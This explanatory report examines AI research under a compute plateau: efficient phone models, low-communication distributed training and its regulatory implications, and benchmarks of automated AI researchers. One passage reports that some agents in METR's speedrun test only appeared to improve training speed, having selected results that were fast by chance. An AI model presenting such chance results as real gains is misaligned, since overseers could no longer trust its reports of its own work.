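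Other parts of these phone models come from research on large language models, including reasoning before answering and drafting several tokens ahead. *MobileMoE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Meta, adapts mixture of experts to phones. Its models use 0.3 to 0.9 billion of their 1.3 to 5.3 billion parameters for each token, and they matched or beat leading dense phone models with 2 to 4 times fewer operations. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance considers the approach hard on phones because all the experts have to be loaded into memory, and often less than 4 gigabytes is free. The largest MobileMoE model would need about 2.7 gigabytes with 4-bit weights.

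### Which ideas spread

| Idea | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Low-precision weights | Spread from phones to large models |
| Separate filtering and mixing | Used in phone networks and some large vision models, but not in the main layers of large language models |
| Inverted bottleneck | Spread to large vision models; language models already had a similar shape |
| Distillation | Used everywhere, but did not originate on phones |
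| 2-bit weights | Gemma 4 uses them only in its phone models |
| Extra lookup tables for each layer | Stayed in Gemma's phone models; DeepSeek has a related table |
| Search for the fewest operations | Absent from published accounts of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 4 |
| One model nested inside another | In Gemma 3n; Google trained the Gemma 4 phone models in separate runs |

Low-precision weights can be traced most clearly from phones to large models. Google trains Gemma 4 to tolerate the rounding errors that low precision causes, and credits the method to a 2018 paper on running networks with integer arithmetic. Five of that paper's eight authors had also co-written *MobileNets*. Google now also applies the method to its 31-billion-parameter model, which low precision shrinks from 64 gigabytes to 19. DeepSeek's 8-bit training, a separate development, speeds up training itself.

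Language models did not need to borrow the inverted bottleneck from phone networks, because the original Transformer, published the year before MobileNetV2, already had layers that widen their data fourfold and then narrow it. Distillation is also older than the phone networks. Howard and colleagues described it as an existing method that worked well alongside theirs.

Gemma 3n's extra tables hold information about each token for every layer of the model. A phone can keep these tables outside its fast memory, so a model with 5 billion parameters needs to keep only about 2 billion of them there. DeepSeek's Engram table saves fast memory in the same way, although there is no evidence that DeepSeek took the idea from Google. Google removed the extra tables from a later model that compares text, images and video, because they hold information only about text. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports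 slightly better scores without them.

### What the case predicts for a plateau

Research on models for phones made fast progress on a nearly fixed compute budget. In two years, ImageNet accuracy rose from 70.6 percent with 569 million operations per image to 77.1 percent with 390 million. If compute stopped growing at the frontier, similar gains in the efficiency of running models would be plausible.

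Phones are much weaker evidence about training, because a phone limits only the finished model. Google trained the two smallest Gemma 4 models on 4,096 and 6,144 of its own chips, more than the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3. The chips differ, though, and Google did not publish how long the runs took. Architecture search trains many candidate networks, and distillation needs a larger model to learn from. Phone developers could use both because somebody had plenty of compute elsewhere. If frontier compute stopped growing, the search and the larger model would use the same limited chips as everything else. Hernandez and Brown's training record is the best evidence that the gains carry over to training, but it covers a low target accuracy and counts operations instead of time.

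Models that need less compute to run could still help research when the number of chips is fixed. Dehghani and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning work was running models. If a company used 80 percent of its chips that way and halved the compute needed, the share left for training and experiments could rise from 20 to 60 percent. Leading laboratories already use far more than 20 percent of their compute for research, so they would gain less. Cheaper models could also attract enough new users to take up the freed chips.

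The phone networks also suggest that efficiency work loses value when the scarce resource changes. Their designers saved arithmetic, and most of those savings mattered less once phones ran language models, which were limited by memory bandwidth. Researchers can also mistake a temporary limit for a lasting one. Tan and Le wrote in 2019 that the field had "already hit the hardware memory limit", so further accuracy gains would need better efficiency. The model they were referring to had 557 million parameters. A year later, GPT-3 had about 300 times as many.

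## Training across scattered computers with little communication

A developer with enough chips to train a large model may be unable to run them in one place because the local grid lacks the power or the chips belong to many owners. Low-communication training tries to solve this by splitting the work across separate groups of computers that rarely exchange updates.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

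Developers usually spread training over many chips by data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the same batch of text. It uses that part to calculate a gradient, which contains one suggested adjustment for every parameter. The groups then average their gradients and make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. They have to do this at every step, and DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 steps.

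A model with 10 billion parameters has a gradient of about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Sending it over a link of 1 gigabit a second takes 160 seconds. The table assumes that each step takes 10 seconds to compute and that the chips wait while the data moves.

| Steps between exchanges | Computing time | Sending time | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 160 seconds | 94% |
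| 10 | 100 seconds | 160 seconds | 62% |
| 100 | 1,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 14% |
| 500 | 5,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 3% |

At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 by ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025).

### Training separately and merging the results

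Because the groups exchange only every 500 steps, their copies of the model drift apart in between, and they need a way to merge the differing copies. In *DiLoCo* (short for distributed low-communication training), Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed the method that most later work builds on.

Every group starts a round with the same parameters, θ. Each then trains its own copy on its own share of the text for H steps, using a standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). At the end of the round, group m has parameters θ_m and sends only the difference, θ − θ_m. With M groups, the average difference is

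Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient. It keeps a running total v of past differences, called momentum, and updates the shared parameters:

v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + 0.9v)

η is the outer learning rate. All the groups then copy the new θ and start the next round. Without momentum and with η equal to 1, the method just averages the groups' models, which Douillard and colleagues found worked poorly. Momentum carries part of each round's movement into the next, so changes that point the same way over several rounds build up and opposing changes tend to cancel.

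The first tests used small models. Douillard and colleagues used DiLoCo to train a 150-million-parameter model on eight groups of chips that exchanged parameter differences every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, better than the 15.30 from ordinary data parallelism with the same text and compute. The ordinary run took as long as DiLoCo but used very large batches, which waste some compute. Ordinary training that split the same compute into eight times as many small steps took longer but reached 14.72.

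When the groups of computers communicated every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9 percent. Adding groups soon brought little benefit. When each group trained for a fixed number of steps, going from 8 groups to 64 used eight times the compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

### What splitting a run costs

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google (2025) measured how DiLoCo's performance changes with model size. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on one, two, four and eight groups that exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with the learning rates and batch size retuned for each combination of model size and number of groups. They used the results to predict good settings for models with 4 billion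 and 10 billion parameters, then trained those models to check the predictions.

The table shows the change in loss compared with ordinary training on the same amount of text.

| Parameters | Two groups | Four groups | Eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
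| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, so a researcher with only enough compute for tiny models would think the method much worse than it is. But the penalty may not keep shrinking. With four groups, the penalty calculated from the losses was 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 percent at 4 billion and 0.29 percent at 10 billion. The two largest models used predicted settings instead of tuned ones, which could explain why the improvement stopped.

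These small increases in loss are equivalent to a noticeable reduction in compute. In Charles and colleagues' fit for ordinary training, loss scales as model size to the power −0.095, or as compute to the power −0.048 when the amount of text grows in proportion to model size. By this fit, a 1.1 percent higher loss is equivalent to having about a fifth less compute, and a 0.3 percent higher loss to having about 6 percent less.

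DiLoCo also helps slightly with a single group, where it is ordinary training with an extra momentum step every 30 steps. Its loss was 0.4 percent lower than ordinary training's at 2.4 billion parameters and 0.2 percent lower at 10 billion. This gain is equivalent to 4 to 8 percent of compute, and a laboratory with one small cluster could use it. Part of the split runs' good results therefore comes from the better optimizer. At 10 billion parameters, training with four groups loses about 10 percent of the compute compared with single-group DiLoCo.

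Nobody knows how large the penalty would be with hundreds or thousands of groups. Epoch AI calculates from the same study that going from one group to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times the compute of a single site. This estimate extrapolates from eight groups to 10,000, and it ignores that the penalty is smaller for larger models.

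### Sending less and waiting less

Developers can also shrink each exchange by using fewer bits per number or sending only the largest changes. SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo, does both. It divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Every number it sends takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072. That is 146 times less data, on top of the reduction from exchanging less often. Each group stores what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's differences, so it eventually sends small changes that persist.

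Other methods communicate at every step but send only part of the gradient. One of these, FlexDeMo, from *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar loss to full synchronisation and trained substantially faster.

Plain DiLoCo still needs a fast link briefly at the end of each round, and the chips sit idle while the data moves. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) addresses the first problem by dividing the parameters into fragments and exchanging them at different times, which spreads out the traffic. It addresses the second by letting the groups keep training during a transfer and apply the merged fragment a few steps late.

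Groups in this version must still keep pace with one another, so one broken chip can delay them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind, 2026) removes that requirement. A central program running on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever groups have reported, merges them and sends the result back. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text since their last update. A group that fails drops out of the merge and catches up when it returns.

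The team simulated chips that each fail once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million would have a failure every 26 seconds. The table shows the share of chip time spent on useful training. The ordinary run is elastic, meaning it can continue with fewer chips after a short pause.

| Simulated chips | Ordinary elastic training | Eight decoupled groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% |
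| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% |

A chart in Google DeepMind's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) puts ordinary training at only 27 percent when the failure rate is high. This matches the team's figure for 1.2 million chips without elasticity, so the chart makes Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage look larger than it would be over a well-run cluster.

Model quality barely fell in these tests. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with eight groups and no failures, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. The average was also 69.8 with failures simulated for 1.2 million chips. The largest model in the comparison had 9 billion parameters, which is small for Google.

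Decoupled groups can also use different chips. The team combined two kinds of Google's AI chips, whose speeds differed by up to 18 percent, and added some random variation. Waiting for every group at each merge left 16 percent of chip time unused. Merging as soon as any group was ready used all the chip time, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short waiting period, which let most groups join each merge without making the chips stop, brought the score back to 37.0.

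*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) aims to cut the communication that makes groups of computers wait. *HeLoCo* (2026) adapts asynchronous training to groups with unequal data and devices.

### Training runs over the internet

Prime Intellect, a company that builds decentralised training networks, ran the first large test of DiLoCo over ordinary internet connections. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in 42 days. Thirty providers contributed up to 14 machines at a time, each with eight H100s. The machines trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, between exchanges, and sent 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

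| Machines' locations | Median exchange time | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

Machines could join and leave during training, but when 4 of 12 dropped out at once, the run became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

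The finished model, INTELLECT-1, was mediocre. It scored 37.5 percent on MMLU, while Meta's LLaMA models, trained in data centers on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1 percent with 7 billion parameters and 46.9 percent with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored lower than both. The models were trained on different text, so it is impossible to say how much of this gap the communication method caused.

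In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) described using SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could take part. At least 70 participants did, with an average of 17 contributing to each merge. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so computing took up 94.5 percent of the time. The model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, but the computers spent far less time waiting.

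The project lets anyone join and pays contributors through a blockchain, which makes cheating possible. A checking program tests whether each participant's update lowers the loss on a small sample of text. It also compares the improvement on text assigned to the participant with the improvement on other text, which helps catch people who copy someone else's update. About 24 participants submitted updates at any time, but the run included updates from only 17. If they all contributed similar hardware, the run used about two thirds of the available computing time, not 94.5 percent.

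| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| K2, trained in a data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained in a data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |
| Consilience, trained over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 |

Covenant-72B is about as good as data-center models of its size, such as Llama 2, and much better than models from earlier internet runs. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, and Covenant-72B trained on a newer, heavily filtered dataset. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better text can easily improve a model as much as several times the compute would, so the training method could have caused a substantial loss that the comparison doesn't show. A controlled test would need a data-center run with the same text and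 model design.

Contributors to these runs needed professional hardware because every group held a full copy of the model. Pluralis Research instead split the model's layers between computers, so that each one stores only part of the model. The computers must send each other the data that flows between layers at every step, and Pluralis compresses that data about a hundredfold. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The model's loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run throughout.

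Reinforcement learning is easier to split up. Most of the compute goes into writing attempts at problems, and a finished attempt is a short piece of text, much smaller than a gradient with billions of numbers. The computers that write attempts can also use a model that is a few updates old. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way on an open network. Epoch AI reports that the computers writing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

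### How far internet training can scale

The largest training runs over the internet still use far less compute than frontier runs. By the 6ND rule, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, Pluralis's model 2.6 × 10²² and Covenant-72B 4.8 × 10²³. Compared with Covenant-72B, DeepSeek-V3 took about seven times as much compute, and today's largest pretraining runs take about a thousand times as much.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that both trends will hold. Finding enough chips is a bigger obstacle than bandwidth, because developers have not yet combined all the known ways of saving bandwidth.

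Two earlier projects suggest how much computing power a network could gather. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers for protein research, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money, has equipment worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI expects decentralised networks to grow 30- to 3,000-fold but not to reach the frontier this decade.

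Slower growth at the frontier would, in theory, let internet training runs catch up sooner. If frontier runs grew 2.5-fold a year and internet runs 20-fold, a thousandfold gap would close in a little over three years. But a chip shortage would make it harder to persuade owners to lend their chips, and the 20-fold growth started from a very small base. Covenant-72B, which was already training when Epoch AI published its estimate, is within the range of the largest internet runs at that time.

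### Linked data centers inside one company

A large company with several sites has much more freedom, because it can pay for fast links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem* describes a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the sites.

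The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that each training step could process up to about 1.1 billion tokens before larger batches became wasteful. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens would then take 1.8 million steps, or 4.8 seconds per step if the run finished in 100 days. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel through fibre between the sites. Sending the gradient over links of 6 million gigabits a second takes roughly another 200 milliseconds, so the whole exchange takes under 5 percent of the step.

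The network would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. At these prices, the company would not need DiLoCo. It could use ordinary data parallelism, exchanging gradients at every step, without losing quality. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings this way, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

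Low-communication methods are useful when such fibre doesn't exist yet or the extra capacity is temporary. Douillard reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The speedup is that large because ordinary training copes badly with slow links, not because four regions are faster than one. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

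The same team tested borrowing idle chips by training a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips and expanding to as many as 16 whenever extra capacity was available. The run finished in 62 percent of the original time, compared with 80 percent for ordinary training given the same extra chips. Adding a single group shortened the decoupled run by 10 percent but lengthened the ordinary run by 7 percent, because setting up and synchronising the extra group took more time than it saved.

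Companies will still prefer one large campus when they can get it, since separate sites bring more permits, more points of failure and harder engineering. Epoch AI expects them to split training across sites mainly when a run needs more than about 10 gigawatts. The reason to do so earlier would be a shortage of power. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months to process, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that spreading demand over several counties or states eases the problem.

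### Limits that depend on large sites

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that large training runs need large sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that a data center full of connected chips is easy to detect and belongs to one of a few companies. The paper distinguishes between the challenges of a company spreading a run over its own data centers and those of a community training over the internet, and the two cases affect regulation very differently.

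Regulators could still find all of a company's linked sites, because the sites remain large and the company has to buy chips, power and fibre from suppliers who keep records. But they would have to add up the compute across sites, because a threshold applied to each building separately would miss most of the training run. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips accounts for this by counting groups of linked sites, though its drafters may have to decide whether sites that exchange data every half hour over the public internet are linked.

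Volunteer networks are harder to detect and have no single owner, but so far they are small. Epoch AI concludes that they limit how small a training run can be and still be covered by regulation based on large data centers. This matters most for low compute limits. Covenant-72B used about half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that one proposed international agreement would allow for a training run, and no participant needed more than one eight-chip machine. Volunteer networks today pose no comparable challenge to a rule that covers only runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

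### When splitting pays

Low-communication training lets scattered chips train a model together, but it doesn't reduce the operations the model needs and usually adds some. Suppose eight equal sites spend 95 percent of their time computing, and merging their results wastes a third of the compute, in line with Epoch AI's factor of 1.5. Together they do the work of about five sites (8 × 0.95 / 1.5). A developer that can only get power or permission for small sites can therefore do about five times as much as it could with one site, but 37 percent less than if it could put the same chips in one building.

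A compute plateau therefore makes this research valuable only in some cases. If chip production keeps growing but the grid cannot supply large sites, splitting training across smaller sites gets around the power limit. If the number of chips is fixed, splitting can bring idle chips into use, which is a one-time gain. It can also keep older chips useful, as Google's mixed-hardware test suggests, and those chips would be needed for longer if few new ones were made.

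Fault tolerance helps even when the stock of chips is fixed, but the gain grows with the number of chips. In Google's simulation, decoupling raised useful work by about half at 1.2 million chips and by 11 percent at 150,000. A laboratory with 2,000 chips in one building would gain very little, because its cluster rarely fails.

DiLoCo also wouldn't help much with slow links inside a cluster, such as those between DeepSeek's H800s. It assumes that each group of chips can train a full copy of the model on its own, and a copy of a large model has to be split over many chips that exchange data constantly.

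## Automated researchers and judgment formed while compute was growing

A laboratory has to decide, before it sees any results, whether to use its chips for low-communication training, a smaller cache or better data. Research taste is skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth the compute they need. Taste matters more when compute plateaus, because a laboratory can't make up for a wasted experiment by buying more chips. But people and AI systems acquired their taste while compute was growing several-fold a year, and part of it may be wrong once growth stops.

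### How people and AI systems learn taste

Researchers develop judgment about which ideas are promising by reading papers, running experiments and seeing which ideas other laboratories adopt. Anyone who entered the field after 2012 has seen training runs grow throughout their career. Published papers leave out most failures, and the well-known ideas are mostly ones that kept working as compute grew.

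Language models learn from the same papers in pretraining, and some researchers now train them to judge ideas directly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* trained a model on 700,000 matched pairs of papers, using citation counts as the sign of quality. The model judged papers better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) used journals' publication decisions instead. On a test of research pitches in management, eleven leading models barely beat chance, while models trained on the journals' decisions did better.

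This kind of training rewards models for agreeing with past judgments. A paper's citations depend partly on how much compute became available after publication. A method that needed ten times more compute to beat the old one could still become widely cited, because compute was growing 4.1-fold a year and would increase tenfold in under two years. A model trained on citations would probably learn to favour such methods, and the data would not show that this preference depends on compute growth.

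Some tests of taste have the same bias. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the work that human research communities chose to do in four areas, including machine learning systems and automated research. The agents fell well short, mainly because they were poor at turning a general direction into a concrete approach. But if compute had just stopped growing, an agent that recognised the community's plans as outdated would score badly. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, also uses human preferences as its standard. On its 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, experienced researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 does so 60 percent of the time.

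Reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But developers can easily reward a model for improving a small training run that finishes in minutes. An automated researcher may therefore combine a preference for scale, learned from papers, with skills learned only on tiny models.

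### Six habits from the growth years

**Preferring methods whose advantage grows with compute.** While compute grew fivefold a year, a method that trailed its rivals could overtake them within a year or two. On a plateau, a method that needs more compute than is available to overtake its rivals will never do so. Methods that have already overtaken their rivals, such as the Transformer, keep their lead. A plateau also makes it safe to rely on methods that stop working only at very large scale. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering web text to be one of these.

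**Ignoring gains under twofold.** When compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a 20 percent efficiency gain equals about seven weeks of growth, and testing it and building it into a large training program may take longer than that. Without growth, ten such gains would add up to a sixfold improvement if they multiplied, but they often don't, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined several changes to the Transformer. Small gains are also hard to tell from noise. If results vary by the same amount from run to run, confirming a 5 percent gain takes about 200 times as many runs as confirming a doubling, so a laboratory short of chips still has reason to skip some small gains.

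**Waiting for the next chips.** Suppose that a computation would take T years on the compute a laboratory can afford today, and that this compute grows g-fold a year. A laboratory that waits t years before starting finishes after

t + T/g^t

years. Waiting brings the finish forward only if T is longer than 1/ln g. That is 8.5 months at 4.1-fold growth, 13 months at 2.5-fold and almost four years at 1.3-fold. With no growth, waiting never helps. If the limit is electricity, though, new chips that do more operations per watt are still worth waiting for. A restricted laboratory can also wait for its rivals to publish better methods.

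While compute was growing, each generation of models was several times larger than the last, which exposed bad extrapolations from small trial runs. The Kaplan rule, for example, lasted only about two years. A plateau removes that check, and scarce chips may push researchers towards even smaller trials, where unsuitable training settings can mislead them. But the final run also stays the same size from year to year, so a laboratory can compare its trials with several final runs at one scale and learn which trial results to believe.

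Compute was the scarcest resource for years, so developers treated text and communication between chips as plentiful. They trained once on fresh text and connected all their chips with fast links. If only compute stops growing, text becomes less scarce relative to compute, and the assumption about text becomes more accurate. It fails when text runs out first, since developers then need repeated passes over the same text, much stronger weight decay and ensembles. The assumption about communication fails when chips are scattered or have slow links, as DeepSeek's H800s did.

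Sutton's advice against building knowledge of a problem into AI systems depends on compute growing fast enough for general methods to soon overtake hand-built ones. If compute plateaus, a hand-built system can keep its advantage. Plentiful automated labour would also make complicated systems easier to maintain, which removes part of his objection to them. But a plateau doesn't restore advantages that have already disappeared. For example, a developer that already has a large compute budget would gain nothing by putting convolutional layers back into Vision Transformers.

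### Judgments about scale and judgments about speed

Some of these habits rest on what works at a given amount of compute, and others on how soon more will arrive. If compute stopped growing at the scale of today's largest runs, leading laboratories would still know which designs work at that scale, and their preference for general methods would still be mostly right. Their main mistakes would be waiting too long for more compute, dismissing small improvements and investing in ideas that need a hundred times as much compute.

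The shift would be harder for a laboratory that lost most of its compute, since its researchers would also have to work at a scale they no longer know. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would put every leading developer in this position. They could draw on experience from when runs of that size were at the frontier, but many current methods did not exist then.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well automated researchers choose experiments by having a separate agent carry them out. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. The agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports back to the Researcher, which then chooses the next experiment. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, and every model made six attempts at each task.

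The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, training small language models and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote them from scratch and keep them secret, so models can't recall solutions. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and budgets. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

A model's compute multiplier is the compute the baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. If the best expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. The final score uses a different scale, on which a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

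| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 | 25 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). But its final results were only 14 percent better, so it mainly reached a good solution sooner. This is still valuable when compute plateaus, because the saved chip time can go to other experiments.

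The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. If this rate continued and carried over to large-scale research, better choices would be worth a 16-fold increase in experiment compute each year, far more than hardware growth has ever provided. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better taste alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51 to 88 percent. That calculation assumes that models improve equally fast at choosing which problems to work on, an ability TasteVal doesn't measure.

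The advantage may not carry over to a plateau. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, which would hurt most when progress comes from small gains. Models also did worse without a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

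Models produced no new ideas by the study's strict standard, which required a component missing from the published literature. Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 final submissions and found none that met it. The human experts had none either, so the result may reflect the limits of what anyone can invent in 40 hours of chip time more than a difference between people and models.

TasteVal also leaves out the compute that runs the Researcher. When Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, it used experiments 1.38 times as efficiently on six tasks, but the total cost rose 53 percent. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, and 40 hours of chip time at the study's price accounts for only $100 of that. If a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, it must divide them between thinking and experiments, so a fair measure of taste would count both.

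### Speed records and autoresearch

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. From May 2024 to March 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR (2026) classified all 77 records by how original the idea was. The average record made training about 4.6 percent faster, but together the records made it 31 times as fast. Fairly simple ideas alone accounted for about a 21-fold speedup. These results are strong evidence that small gains are worth pursuing when hardware is fixed.

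The contest took place while compute was growing, though. By METR's count, ideas imported from other research contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. Many of the imported ideas came from groups with growing budgets. Muon, an optimizer invented in the contest, later helped train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

By March 2026, four of the records credited AI agents alongside people. One system, *Aster* (2026), cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by improving how the program uses memory. Another, Station, discovered that one of the program's settings had had no effect in the compiled code for months. METR judged all four contributions fairly shallow, but no more so than many recent human ones. Agents had improved quickly since *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), in which leading models struggled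 to match past records even when given an exact description of the changes.

In July 2026, METR (2026) examined how much agents achieve for a given amount of money. Two prolific contestants suggested that a 1 percent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,400 in labour. METR then did six long agent runs starting from a recent record and estimated each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget beyond which a person would achieve more for the same money. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

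GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only appeared to. When METR retested the final programs from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, they were no faster than the starting point, because the agents had selected results that were fast by chance. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks the agents used experiments inefficiently because they had continuous access to four eight-chip machines and little reason to use them sparingly. An agent with a tight limit on compute might behave differently, but these runs didn't test that.

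Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, tested whether an agent's discoveries hold up in a larger model. In his "autoresearch" system, an agent edits a small model's training code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the model improves, and repeats. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes. Karpathy applied all 20 to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. The time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*.

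The changes therefore carried over across one doubling in depth, but even the larger model is tiny. Some of the changes may depend on the five-minute limit. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes another session in which the largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Smaller batches fit more updates into a short run, but they can leave a large cluster with too little work to divide among its chips. In the same session, one group of parameters turned out to lack regularisation, and fixing an oversight like that seems more likely to help at other scales.

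Karpathy expects leading laboratories to let groups of agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to "increasingly larger scales". Companies already test ideas in roughly this way, and the process would miss any idea that starts to outperform existing methods only at scales larger than the first trial.

### What the tests held fixed

None of these tests rewarded a researcher for choices made under a different rate of compute growth. The speedrun fixes the hardware and the target. Autoresearch fixes the time for each trial, and Karpathy later checked the results at one larger size. METR varied how much its agents spent in total, but the model they were trying to speed up stayed the same size.

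Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to varying the budget. They recalculated their results with every attempt cut off at various points between 5 and 40 hours. The ranking of models barely changed, and from 10 hours onwards Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 times as efficient as the experts. The result therefore doesn't depend on one stopping point, but the recalculation doesn't show whether models adapt to a different budget, because both they and the experts had planned for 40 hours.

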